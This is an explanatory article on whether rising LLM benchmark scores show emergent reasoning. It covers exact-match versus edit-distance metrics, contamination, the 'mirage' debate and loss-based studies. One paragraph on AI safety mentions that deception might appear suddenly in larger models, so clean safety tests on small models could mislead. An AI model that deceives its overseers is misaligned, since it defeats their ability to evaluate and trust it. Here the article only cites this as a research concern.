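# Whether benchmark gains show emergent reasoning: metrics, contamination and altered test problems

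## What benchmark scores are taken to show about reasoning

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2020, scores on benchmarks of mathematics and other reasoning have climbed steeply, and some have jumped from the level of guessing to competence between one model size and the next. Many people in the field read these gains as a sign that reasoning appears in language models once they are large enough. Critics think that at least some of the gains have other causes, such as the way testers score answers or the presence of test questions in the training data.

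The argument tends to run two questions together: whether a gain is abrupt, and whether it reflects reasoning.

### How a language model takes a test

To test a model, the tester gives it a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. The prompt usually contains a few worked examples followed by the real question. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the prompts for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Each prompt starts with a line introducing questions on a subject, gives up to five questions with their answers, then asks the real question and ends with the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most likely letter counts as its choice. The model writes no explanation, and random guessing scores 25%.

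Most mathematics benchmarks require a free-form answer. In one problem from the benchmark GSM8K, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The reference solution, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, calculates 24 clips for May and 72 in total, then repeats 72 alone on a marked last line. A grading program extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with that number. Under exact match, the usual metric (the rule that turns outputs into a score), an answer gets 1 if it is wholly right and 0 otherwise, with no credit for the steps before it.

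Testers can run the same benchmark in quite different ways and still report the results under the same name. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained their models to use a calculator. In the GSM8K tests reported in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the models had to do their own arithmetic.

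The most important change in procedure was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples in the prompt include their intermediate steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt's example gave only an answer, but when the example included its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Eight handwritten examples with steps more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The method did not help models below roughly 100 billion parameters, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The team also tested whether the steps themselves improved accuracy. Accuracy fell back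 to about the level of ordinary prompting when the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or gave its steps only after the answer. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of steps before answering.

### The benchmarks

Five names come up again and again.

- BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 separate benchmarks, on subjects from arithmetic to unscrambling words to answering questions in Persian.
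- MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, among them elementary mathematics, law and medicine. Its makers put expert accuracy at about 90%. Online workers with no special training got 34.5%.
- GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems in grade-school mathematics. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to do them all.
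- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tried 20 of them on a few university students. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model of the day managed 6.9% on the benchmark.
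- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is one of the competitions that MATH draws on, and its problems sit at level 5. Researchers also use AIME problems as a benchmark in their own right.

Cobbe and colleagues, who built GSM8K, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who built MATH, doubted that making models bigger would be enough to solve these mathematics benchmarks. Extrapolating from the trend across model sizes, they estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K and 10<sup>35</sup> to solve 40% of MATH. The largest model either team had tried, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Within a few years, models passed both marks with far fewer parameters than these 2021 extrapolations had predicted.

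### The claim of emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat near the level of guessing and then rises sharply.

The best-known curve of score against model size is for three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model got 80%. The pattern on MMLU is similar. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%.

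These numbers are striking, but there are very few of them. The jump on MMLU falls between two model sizes that differ thirteenfold, with no measurement in between. Where a jump occurs is also partly a matter of interpretation. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition at the 13-billion model, which scored 8%. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the same work, describes performance on multi-digit addition as flat up to that size.

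The threshold also varies between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where two older models, both more than twice its size, were close to guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested better training data as one possible reason. They also raised an objection to their own claim, that exact match may hide slow progress because it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer improved while the score stayed flat. They still thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU also jump.

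Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow are a particular concern for AI safety. Ganguli and colleagues, then at Anthropic, pointed out that specific abilities can be hard to predict even though pre-training loss falls regularly with scale. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it first trains on, and its decline is regular enough for companies to plan investments around it. Wei and colleagues list deception and the production of harmful content among the things that might appear suddenly. In that case, a clean safety test on a small model would be weak evidence that the next, larger model is safe. If the abruptness comes from the scoring, a finer metric might give warning.

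### What "emergent" means

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as both abrupt and unpredictable, but an ability can have one property without the other. It might jump at exactly the model size someone had forecast, or improve steadily to a level nobody expected. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), also records a looser usage, in which people call an ability emergent simply because it developed during next-token prediction without explicit training for it, whether or not it appeared abruptly.

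Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue for the stricter sense of emergence used in complexity science. On this view, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a short, high-level description is enough to predict what it does. In their standard example, an engineer can predict how water flows from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require a discontinuity. To claim it for a language model, a researcher would have to find compact variables inside the network that explain the model's behaviour.

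The closest they come to an example is a small model that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. This example doesn't involve scaling, and they hesitate even here because another group concluded that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

This seems right as a point about the word, and it has support from outside the field. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty, meaning a property of the whole that the parts lack, as the defining feature of emergence, and notes that nobody has established discontinuity or unpredictability as either necessary or sufficient for it. In practice, however, no benchmark score can meet the stricter standard, because a score records only outward behaviour, so arguments about scores are about abruptness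 and predictability. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the standard, concede that researchers have yet to test most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue against it.

### Abruptness and reasoning

Evidence that a jump in benchmark scores is real, or that it vanishes under another metric, does not settle whether models reason. Suppose a series of models improves smoothly at long multiplication because each one carries out the steps a little more reliably than the last. That may well be an improvement in reasoning, even though there is no jump. Now suppose a model's score leaps because it trained on a web page containing the answers to the test. That jump is real, but it could happen without any reasoning.

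Answering the second question requires some idea of what reasoning is. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) left open whether the models of its time were reasoning at all. This is hard to settle partly because researchers use two definitions of reasoning.

One way to define reasoning is by process. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) defines it as drawing conclusions from available information, and separates how a system reaches an answer from how often the answer is right. By this definition, a model reasons on a test when it takes valid steps toward a goal that is new to it. The goal has to be new because a model can also write valid steps by reciting a solution from its training data.

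A tester who adopts the process definition has to read the model's working. In the chain-of-thought study, Wei and colleagues read the working behind 50 correct GSM8K answers from a 137-billion-parameter model. The steps were sound in 48, and the other two reached the right number by luck. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% came from chains that were almost correct, with a slip in calculation or one step missing. Exact-match scoring therefore gave the model too much credit in two cases and, if nearly correct working deserves credit, too little in 23. Reading the steps cannot establish that they are the computation that produced the answer, and Wei and colleagues leave that question open.

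The other definition is behavioural. A system reasons about a kind of problem if its answers stay right when irrelevant features change, such as the names in a story or the order of the premises in a logic puzzle. This is easier to test because it requires only answers. Mondorf and Plank survey many results of this kind on models from 2024 and earlier. For example, GPT-4 and several rivals had far more trouble with logic problems when the premises came in a different order from the steps of the proof. Overall, Mondorf and Plank conclude that models relied on surface patterns in their training data.

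A failure of this sort is good evidence that a score depended on something besides the logic of the problem. It is weaker evidence that the model was not reasoning, because people fail in related ways. The survey also describes work in which a problem's subject matter swayed both humans and models. Passing is also limited evidence of reasoning. A pocket calculator adds correctly whatever the numbers, and Krakauer and colleagues use calculators as their example of capability without intelligence.

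### Other explanations of a gain

Before crediting a gain to reasoning, researchers need to rule out four mundane explanations. The metric and chance mostly concern whether the jump was real, while contamination and faulty test design mostly concern what the score measures.

The metric has already come up: a rule that gives nothing for partial success can turn steady progress into a cliff.

If a model has probability *p* of solving each of *n* independent problems, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical error due to luck, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that solves half the problems, this is about 1.4 percentage points on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. On a test of 30 problems it is about 9 points, so a gain of 5 points there may be luck. Small tests also have poor resolution, meaning that they cannot register small differences in score. A model that solves one problem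 in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred questions and appear to lack the ability.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad faith, because developers train on text from the open web, which includes the benchmarks. Students gathered the MMLU questions from free online sources, many of the MATH problems are on a public website for competition mathematics, and anyone can download GSM8K with its solutions. Outsiders can rarely check what a particular model trained on, which is why Krakauer and colleagues think it is hard to tell whether a claimed ability is general or rests on memorised examples and shortcuts.

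Some tests also fail to measure what their makers intended. The reference answer may be wrong or the question ambiguous. After repairs to GSM8K, contractors who re-solved a sample of the problems still disagreed on 1.7% of them. A grading program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. When researchers alter problems to see whether a model can still solve them, the new versions may also be harder than the old. This is a confound, because the added difficulty could itself explain a lower score. Such faults can lower a score as easily as raise it, so they are as much a problem for the critics' tests as for the benchmarks.

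## GPT-3 arithmetic and BIG-Bench: the argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo

The suspicion that exact match hides slow progress had appeared by 2022 in both the BIG-Bench paper and Wei and colleagues' paper on emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed it into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued that the error rate per token improves smoothly as models grow, and that certain metrics make this improvement look like a sudden jump. Small test sets and a shortage of large models to test make the effect worse.

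According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer got the idea at a lecture on emergent abilities, where he noticed that many of the examples relied on a few very specific ways of scoring. He and his co-authors added a small mathematical model and a set of falsifiable predictions to the older suspicion. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

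### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The derivation begins with the loss per token, which is known to fall regularly as models get bigger. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>, where *c* is positive and α is negative.

The negative exponent makes the loss shrink as *N* grows. The formula is only an illustration, and the argument would also work with other smooth declines.

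For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives that probability back:

*p* = exp(−loss) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>).

So the chance of a correct token climbs smoothly toward 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the right answer is *L* tokens long, and that the metric is exact match. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is

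exact match ≈ *p*<sup>*L*</sup>.

The alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to change, add or remove to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers that are too long or too short, this is just the average number of wrong tokens:

edit distance ≈ *L*(1 − *p*).

The first formula multiplies by *p* again for every extra token, while the second is a straight line in *p*. For an answer of five tokens they give these values:

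| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

As *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the edit distance falls by half a token each time, while exact-match accuracy rises by 16 points and then 26. Longer answers exaggerate the difference. With 20 tokens, a model gets less than 0.1% of answers right at *p* = 0.7, 12% at 0.9 and 82% at 0.99.

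These formulas are continuous. On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the formula for a single token traces an S-shaped curve. Brando Miranda said in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), an interview about the paper, that sharp jumps should therefore appear even for one-token answers. Raising the formula to the power *L* gives exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>), which is the same S-curve moved to the right. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a five-token answer reaches any given accuracy at about 200 times the model size that a one-token answer needs. A longer answer therefore delays the rise without making it steeper on this axis, so the small models all score near zero. If only a few larger models are tested, the results look like a flat line and one high point.

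The formula can also convert accuracy on whole answers into accuracy per token. If each three-digit sum counts as three tokens, the GPT-3 scores that Ganguli and colleagues reported (under 1%, 8% and 80%) correspond to per-token accuracies of under 22%, then 43%, then 93%. Accuracy per token rises more gradually than accuracy on whole answers, though still steeply.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is false, and in an appendix that the error rate is not constant either. They defend the formula as an approximation that produces curves of the right general shape. For a five-token answer with per-token accuracy *p* = 0.8, independence implies an exact-match score of 33%. The score would be 80% if each answer were entirely right or entirely wrong, and zero if each answer had exactly one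 wrong token. The average number of wrong tokens is 1.0 in all three cases, because it depends only on the per-token error rate and not on whether the errors are related. The smoothness of edit distance is therefore better supported than the predicted shape of the exact-match curve.

Later studies of much longer outputs found that the simple formula fit poorly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on three reasoning models, with tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They report that a constant, independent error rate does not fit the data well. In their account, small errors in attention (the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens) build up during a task, and a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays close to 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones. *LongProc*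 (2025), a benchmark of long procedural outputs, compared several models with the constant-error curve and found that most deteriorated faster than it predicts, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the tasks.

Setting *p*<sup>*H*</sup> equal to one half also gives the number of steps, *H*, that a model completes half the time. That number is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also reports that step accuracy is not constant in practice and that models sometimes correct their mistakes. The same calculation comes up again in the later dispute over long puzzle solutions.

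These problems weaken the formula more than the argument. The answers in the 2023 tests were at most five digits long, and a metric that requires every token to be correct is stricter than one that counts correct tokens, whatever the exact pattern of errors.

### Resolution

The second part of the explanation is that a small test has coarse resolution. On 100 problems, a score can only change in steps of one percentage point, and a model that is right 0.1% of the time will score zero about nine times in ten (0.999<sup>100</sup>). A tester would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

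This problem affects exact match much sooner than edit distance. A model that gets each token right a quarter of the time will produce a correct five-token answer about once in a thousand attempts, so on most tests it scores zero, the same as a model that has learned nothing. Measured by edit distance, it averages 3.75 wrong tokens out of 5, which is easy to distinguish from 5 even on a small test.

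Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, extended the resolution argument by having the model attempt each problem many times instead of writing more problems. The model kept trying until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. They then divided successes by attempts to estimate its true success rate. They trained their own series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that the small ones succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts and that success rates rose steadily with model size.

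The rates followed the formula derived above, exp(−*cN*<sup>−α</sup>) in Hu's notation, closely enough to make forecasts. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the team predicted that the 2.4-billion model would solve 5.987% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that people often cite as emergent, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%, which would probably have shown up as zero on a conventional test.

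This strongly supports half of the mirage argument, though Hu and colleagues reject the rest. They think that a change of metric explains nothing about a sudden rise in exact match, since exact match is what evaluators care about. They kept the strict metric and improved the measurement. Their work is limited because the largest model was small even for 2023, and the method does not suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses obscure the tiny improvements.

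Hu and colleagues also found that the formula failed on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks built around deliberately unnatural patterns. Performance on those five rose smoothly but accelerated with model size faster than the formula allows. They proved that the need to get several steps right can't explain this. If every step obeys the formula, the success rate for the whole chain can never accelerate relative to it, because the hardest step increasingly determines that rate. They suggest that a second, better mechanism inside the network may take over as models grow, but describe their own test of that idea as superficial. Each task had only 20 questions, so the curves may be imprecise.

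### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their main experiment on the GPT-3 family because its arithmetic was the most prominent example of emergence and anyone could query the models. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Given two worked examples in the prompt, the models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers.

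The first prediction was that rescoring the same outputs with edit distance would remove the jump. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy was almost zero for the smaller models, then rose sharply with size. The same answers improved gradually from one size to the next when scored by edit distance, so the difference in the shape of the curves can only come from the scoring.

The second prediction was that if the small models scored zero only because the tests were too small to detect their rare correct answers, larger tests would reveal some. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and found that all the models scored above chance on both tasks, even when graded by exact match.

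The third prediction was that, as the target grew from one digit to five, exact match would fall roughly geometrically and edit distance would worsen roughly in proportion to length. The results matched both parts of the prediction. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for its mathematical model, because it tests the form of the relation between length and score, and not only whether a curve looks smooth.

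Berti and colleagues were not persuaded. In their 2025 survey, they point out that several edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the fit between model and data by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. It is hard to do much better with only four model sizes. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a line through so few points will often look smooth.

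The survey also objects to the second test, in which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted exact match on a logarithmic scale. Each step up the axis multiplies the score by ten, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as a rise from 10% to 100%. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still went from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest, so Berti and colleagues do not think the emergence has evaporated. The logarithmic plot is the right way to show that small models can do a little arithmetic, which undercuts the definition of emergence as an ability that small models lack, but it does not change the size of the rise in accuracy between the smaller models and the largest.

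Edit distance captures how many digits a model got right and ignores how close its answer is in value. In the survey's example, 4237 + 5487 = 9724, a model that answers 2724 is one token away from the correct answer but 7,000 away in value. Edit distance would penalise 9725 just as much, although that answer is off by only 1. Popular accounts of the paper blur this distinction. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the case for partial credit is that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34 is, which is a point about numerical closeness. Sanmi Koyejo, however, describes edit distance to the magazine in terms of how many digits the model got right.

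Edit distance may be good enough for the paper's narrow purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a metric that changes in proportion to the error per token, and edit distance does. But a smooth fall in edit distance does not show that the ability to add grows smoothly.

### Which metrics show jumps

Outsiders had access to GPT-3, but the other model families with claimed emergent abilities were mostly private, so the Stanford team used published BIG-Bench results for those. They reasoned that emergence should appear under every reasonable metric if it is a property of a model on a task, but only under a few if the metric creates it.

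Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo looked for jumps using a score that BIG-Bench's creators had proposed. The score is the difference between a model family's best and worst results on a task, divided by the typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). Results that stay flat except for one large jump get a high score, with a plus or minus sign for the direction. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence.

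The score is only suggestive evidence of emergence, so they also analysed a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Those abilities appeared under only four of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise.

The formula *p*<sup>*L*</sup> does not apply to multiple-choice grade, because the model only picks an option. There, the jump comes from a threshold. Suppose that, on a question with two options, the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 between two model sizes. The grade jumps from 0 to 1, while the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. This second mechanism matters because emergence was claimed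 most often on multiple-choice grade, as the April 2023 version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* notes. But it is somewhat less automatic than the first, because a benchmark score averages over many questions and jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the threshold explanation on LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs BIG-Bench had made available. They used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. In their survey, Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, which is enough to show that changing the metric can remove a jump but far too few to show how often it does.

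In their survey, Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues were too strict in requiring an emergence score above 100. Suppose that four models of increasing size get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which most people would call a jump. The range is 85 points, the steps are 5, 10 and 70, and the typical step is 10, so the score is only 8.5. For the same range to score above 100, the typical step would have to be under 0.85 points, so the line would have to be almost perfectly flat apart from the leap. The count of five metrics out of 39 is therefore probably too low.

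This objection doesn't apply to the hand-annotated figure, which doesn't depend on the score. But that figure doesn't account for how often each metric was used. If nearly all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, nearly all jumps would fall under them whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics and mostly didn't. A count of jumps per use of each metric would be better evidence than a share of all jumps.

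The paper also warns that some sudden rises may be luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which gives close to 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). Someone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will find some by chance, particularly where the tests are small.

### Jumps made to order

In the third part of the paper, the team reversed the argument and set out to produce abrupt new abilities in vision models by changing the metric. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such abilities in these models.

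They began with autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the networks got bigger, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error is below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the same networks appeared to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images as they got bigger.

The team imitated exact-match scoring in two more cases. In the first, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images increased with network size, but when the team gave credit only for classifying every image in a short sequence correctly, the curve resembled a published jump on MMLU. An older kind of image network showed a similar jump on handwritten digits when it had to classify a whole set correctly.

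In the AIhub interview, Miranda compares this to an interventional experiment, in which one changes a single variable and watches the effect. The comparison is fair, and the tests establish that a harsh metric is enough to create an apparent jump in models that improve smoothly. But other causes could produce the same curve, so the evidence that a harsh metric created a particular jump in a language model has to come from the rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA.

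### Wei's reply

In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. If you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. Researchers optimise for what their benchmarks measure, so benchmarks should measure what people want.

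Miranda replies that we don't judge people that way. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes that the student can't do mathematics. This is true of school exams but less true of accountants' work, so the natural metric seems to depend on whether one is asking what a model has learned or whether one can rely on it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts the mirage argument but still thinks that some sharp curves are real. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he imagines an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost certain. Much of what we want from reasoning is similar, because a long chain of steps is useful only if every step is right, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. On this view, the power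 *L* in the formula describes the task, and the metric only reflects it. Barak adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the problem into simple parts before a model has solved it, so there may be no smooth measure to track in advance.

The strongest part of Wei's reply seems to be his point about prediction. He says a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could forecast a jump in exact match. But the hidden progress his own 2022 team found beneath flat scores had not enabled them to predict when the scores would rise. Finding a smooth curve after the fact is much easier than predicting a jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

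Commenters on the LessWrong forum debated the same issue in a thread titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*. One argued that emergence is surprising because it occurs on metrics people chose before they knew the results, while edit distance was chosen afterwards to remove a jump that everyone had already seen. Another replied that partial credit is an obvious idea that anyone might have had beforehand, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look smooth under edit distance and the Brier score. The first asked what such metrics had successfully predicted so far.

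There is now some evidence on this, but it differs between the two kinds of test. For free-form answers, Hu and colleagues showed that at least some strict scores can be forecast from smaller models, given enough attempts per problem. They measured the strict score more finely, which is not quite the smooth substitute Wei had asked for.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict from computing power, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation of a score step by step on five model families and twelve benchmarks, starting with the log of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. On their main example benchmark, this quantity rose reliably with computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about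 90% of questions. The next step compares the correct option with the wrong ones on offer, and it reduced the share of questions with such a reliable trend to about 40%. Converting to the Brier score changed that share little, and converting to accuracy lowered it further.

Performance on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the other three options share the remainder equally, the model picks the right answer. If a single wrong option has the whole 0.6, the model picks that one. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow, and those changes vary widely and do not average out. The Brier score, which had removed the LaMDA jumps in 2023, did not restore predictability. The first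 paper tended to discuss smoothness and predictability together, although a metric can be smooth without being predictable.

Wei also responds to related criticisms. Some people had attributed the apparent jumps to the logarithmic axis for model size, so he replotted one of his examples on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others had said that any curve would look smooth with enough model sizes in between. He agrees that it might, but argues that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part. He also doubts that any change of metric would make performance look predictable on tasks where it gets worse over several model sizes before suddenly improving. Finally, he shows a few BIG-Bench tasks on which partial-credit metrics also jump, though testing this finding properly would require models trained for the purpose.

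### How much the paper claims

Public claims about the paper have often been stronger than those in it. In May 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage existed only because of the programmers' choice of metric. HAI's article concluded that nobody need worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). If it came, Schaeffer said, "we should be able to see it coming." That prediction goes far beyond the paper's arithmetic tests on four sizes of GPT-3.

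Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions. In April 2023 they described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the version published at NeurIPS they called it "possibly responsible for some". They begin the final version's limitations by stating that nothing in the paper shows language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages. They also acknowledge that they could not query several of the models, such as PaLM, and that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which might themselves have thresholds. They allow that, even if their explanation is right, some abilities might really appear abruptly because the law governing a model's improvement changes at a certain size.

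By September 2024, Schaeffer was saying that "the jury is definitely still out" in a podcast interview with Imbue, *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024). He thought emergent abilities might be possible after all. He concluded that forecasting a model's abilities requires considering how the model improves, which metric will score it and how much test data there is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November 2026, similarly holds that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps and not others.

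That verdict on abruptness seems right. The evidence that scoring exaggerated the jump is very good for the GPT-3 sums and suggestive for BIG-Bench as a whole. There was never enough evidence for the stronger claim that all emergence is an illusion, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had dropped it by the end of 2023.

None of this is evidence about whether the models were reasoning, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it is. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, and Schaeffer's 2023 paper deals only with emergent capabilities.

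A program that adds two four-digit numbers column by column but never carries would get respectable partial credit without using the correct method. On random numbers, it gets the last digit right every time and the second-last digit right 55% of the time, but it gets the whole sum right in only about 7% of cases, when no column adds up to ten or more. A second program that follows the full procedure but makes random errors could have a similar edit distance. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to check whether the wrong digits are where the carries should be.

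## Models trained from scratch: whether jumps survive a continuous metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their argument on models trained by others, and for GPT-3 they had only four sizes. Researchers who train their own models can save copies throughout training, or train the same model hundreds of times, and then check whether a jump remains under a metric that registers small improvements. Two teams have done this, and both report that some sudden changes remain.

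### Scores plotted against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots scores against pre-training loss instead of model size, because loss reflects both size and data. A small model trained on a lot of good text can outperform a bigger one trained on less. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computing power.

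Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All of them had nearly the same design and used the same training corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets, six in each language. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

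The checkpoints of all three main models fall on the same curve when their scores are plotted against loss, so a small model and a large one with equal loss score about the same. On most tasks, the checkpoints don't share a curve when scores are plotted against computing power.

On eight of the datasets, which test skills such as trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold was about the same in both languages and for both multiple-choice and free-form answers. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference between the two groups. RACE, one of the eight easier datasets, has multiple-choice exam questions in much the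 same format as MMLU, so the lack of early progress on MMLU is probably not just a failure to grasp the format.

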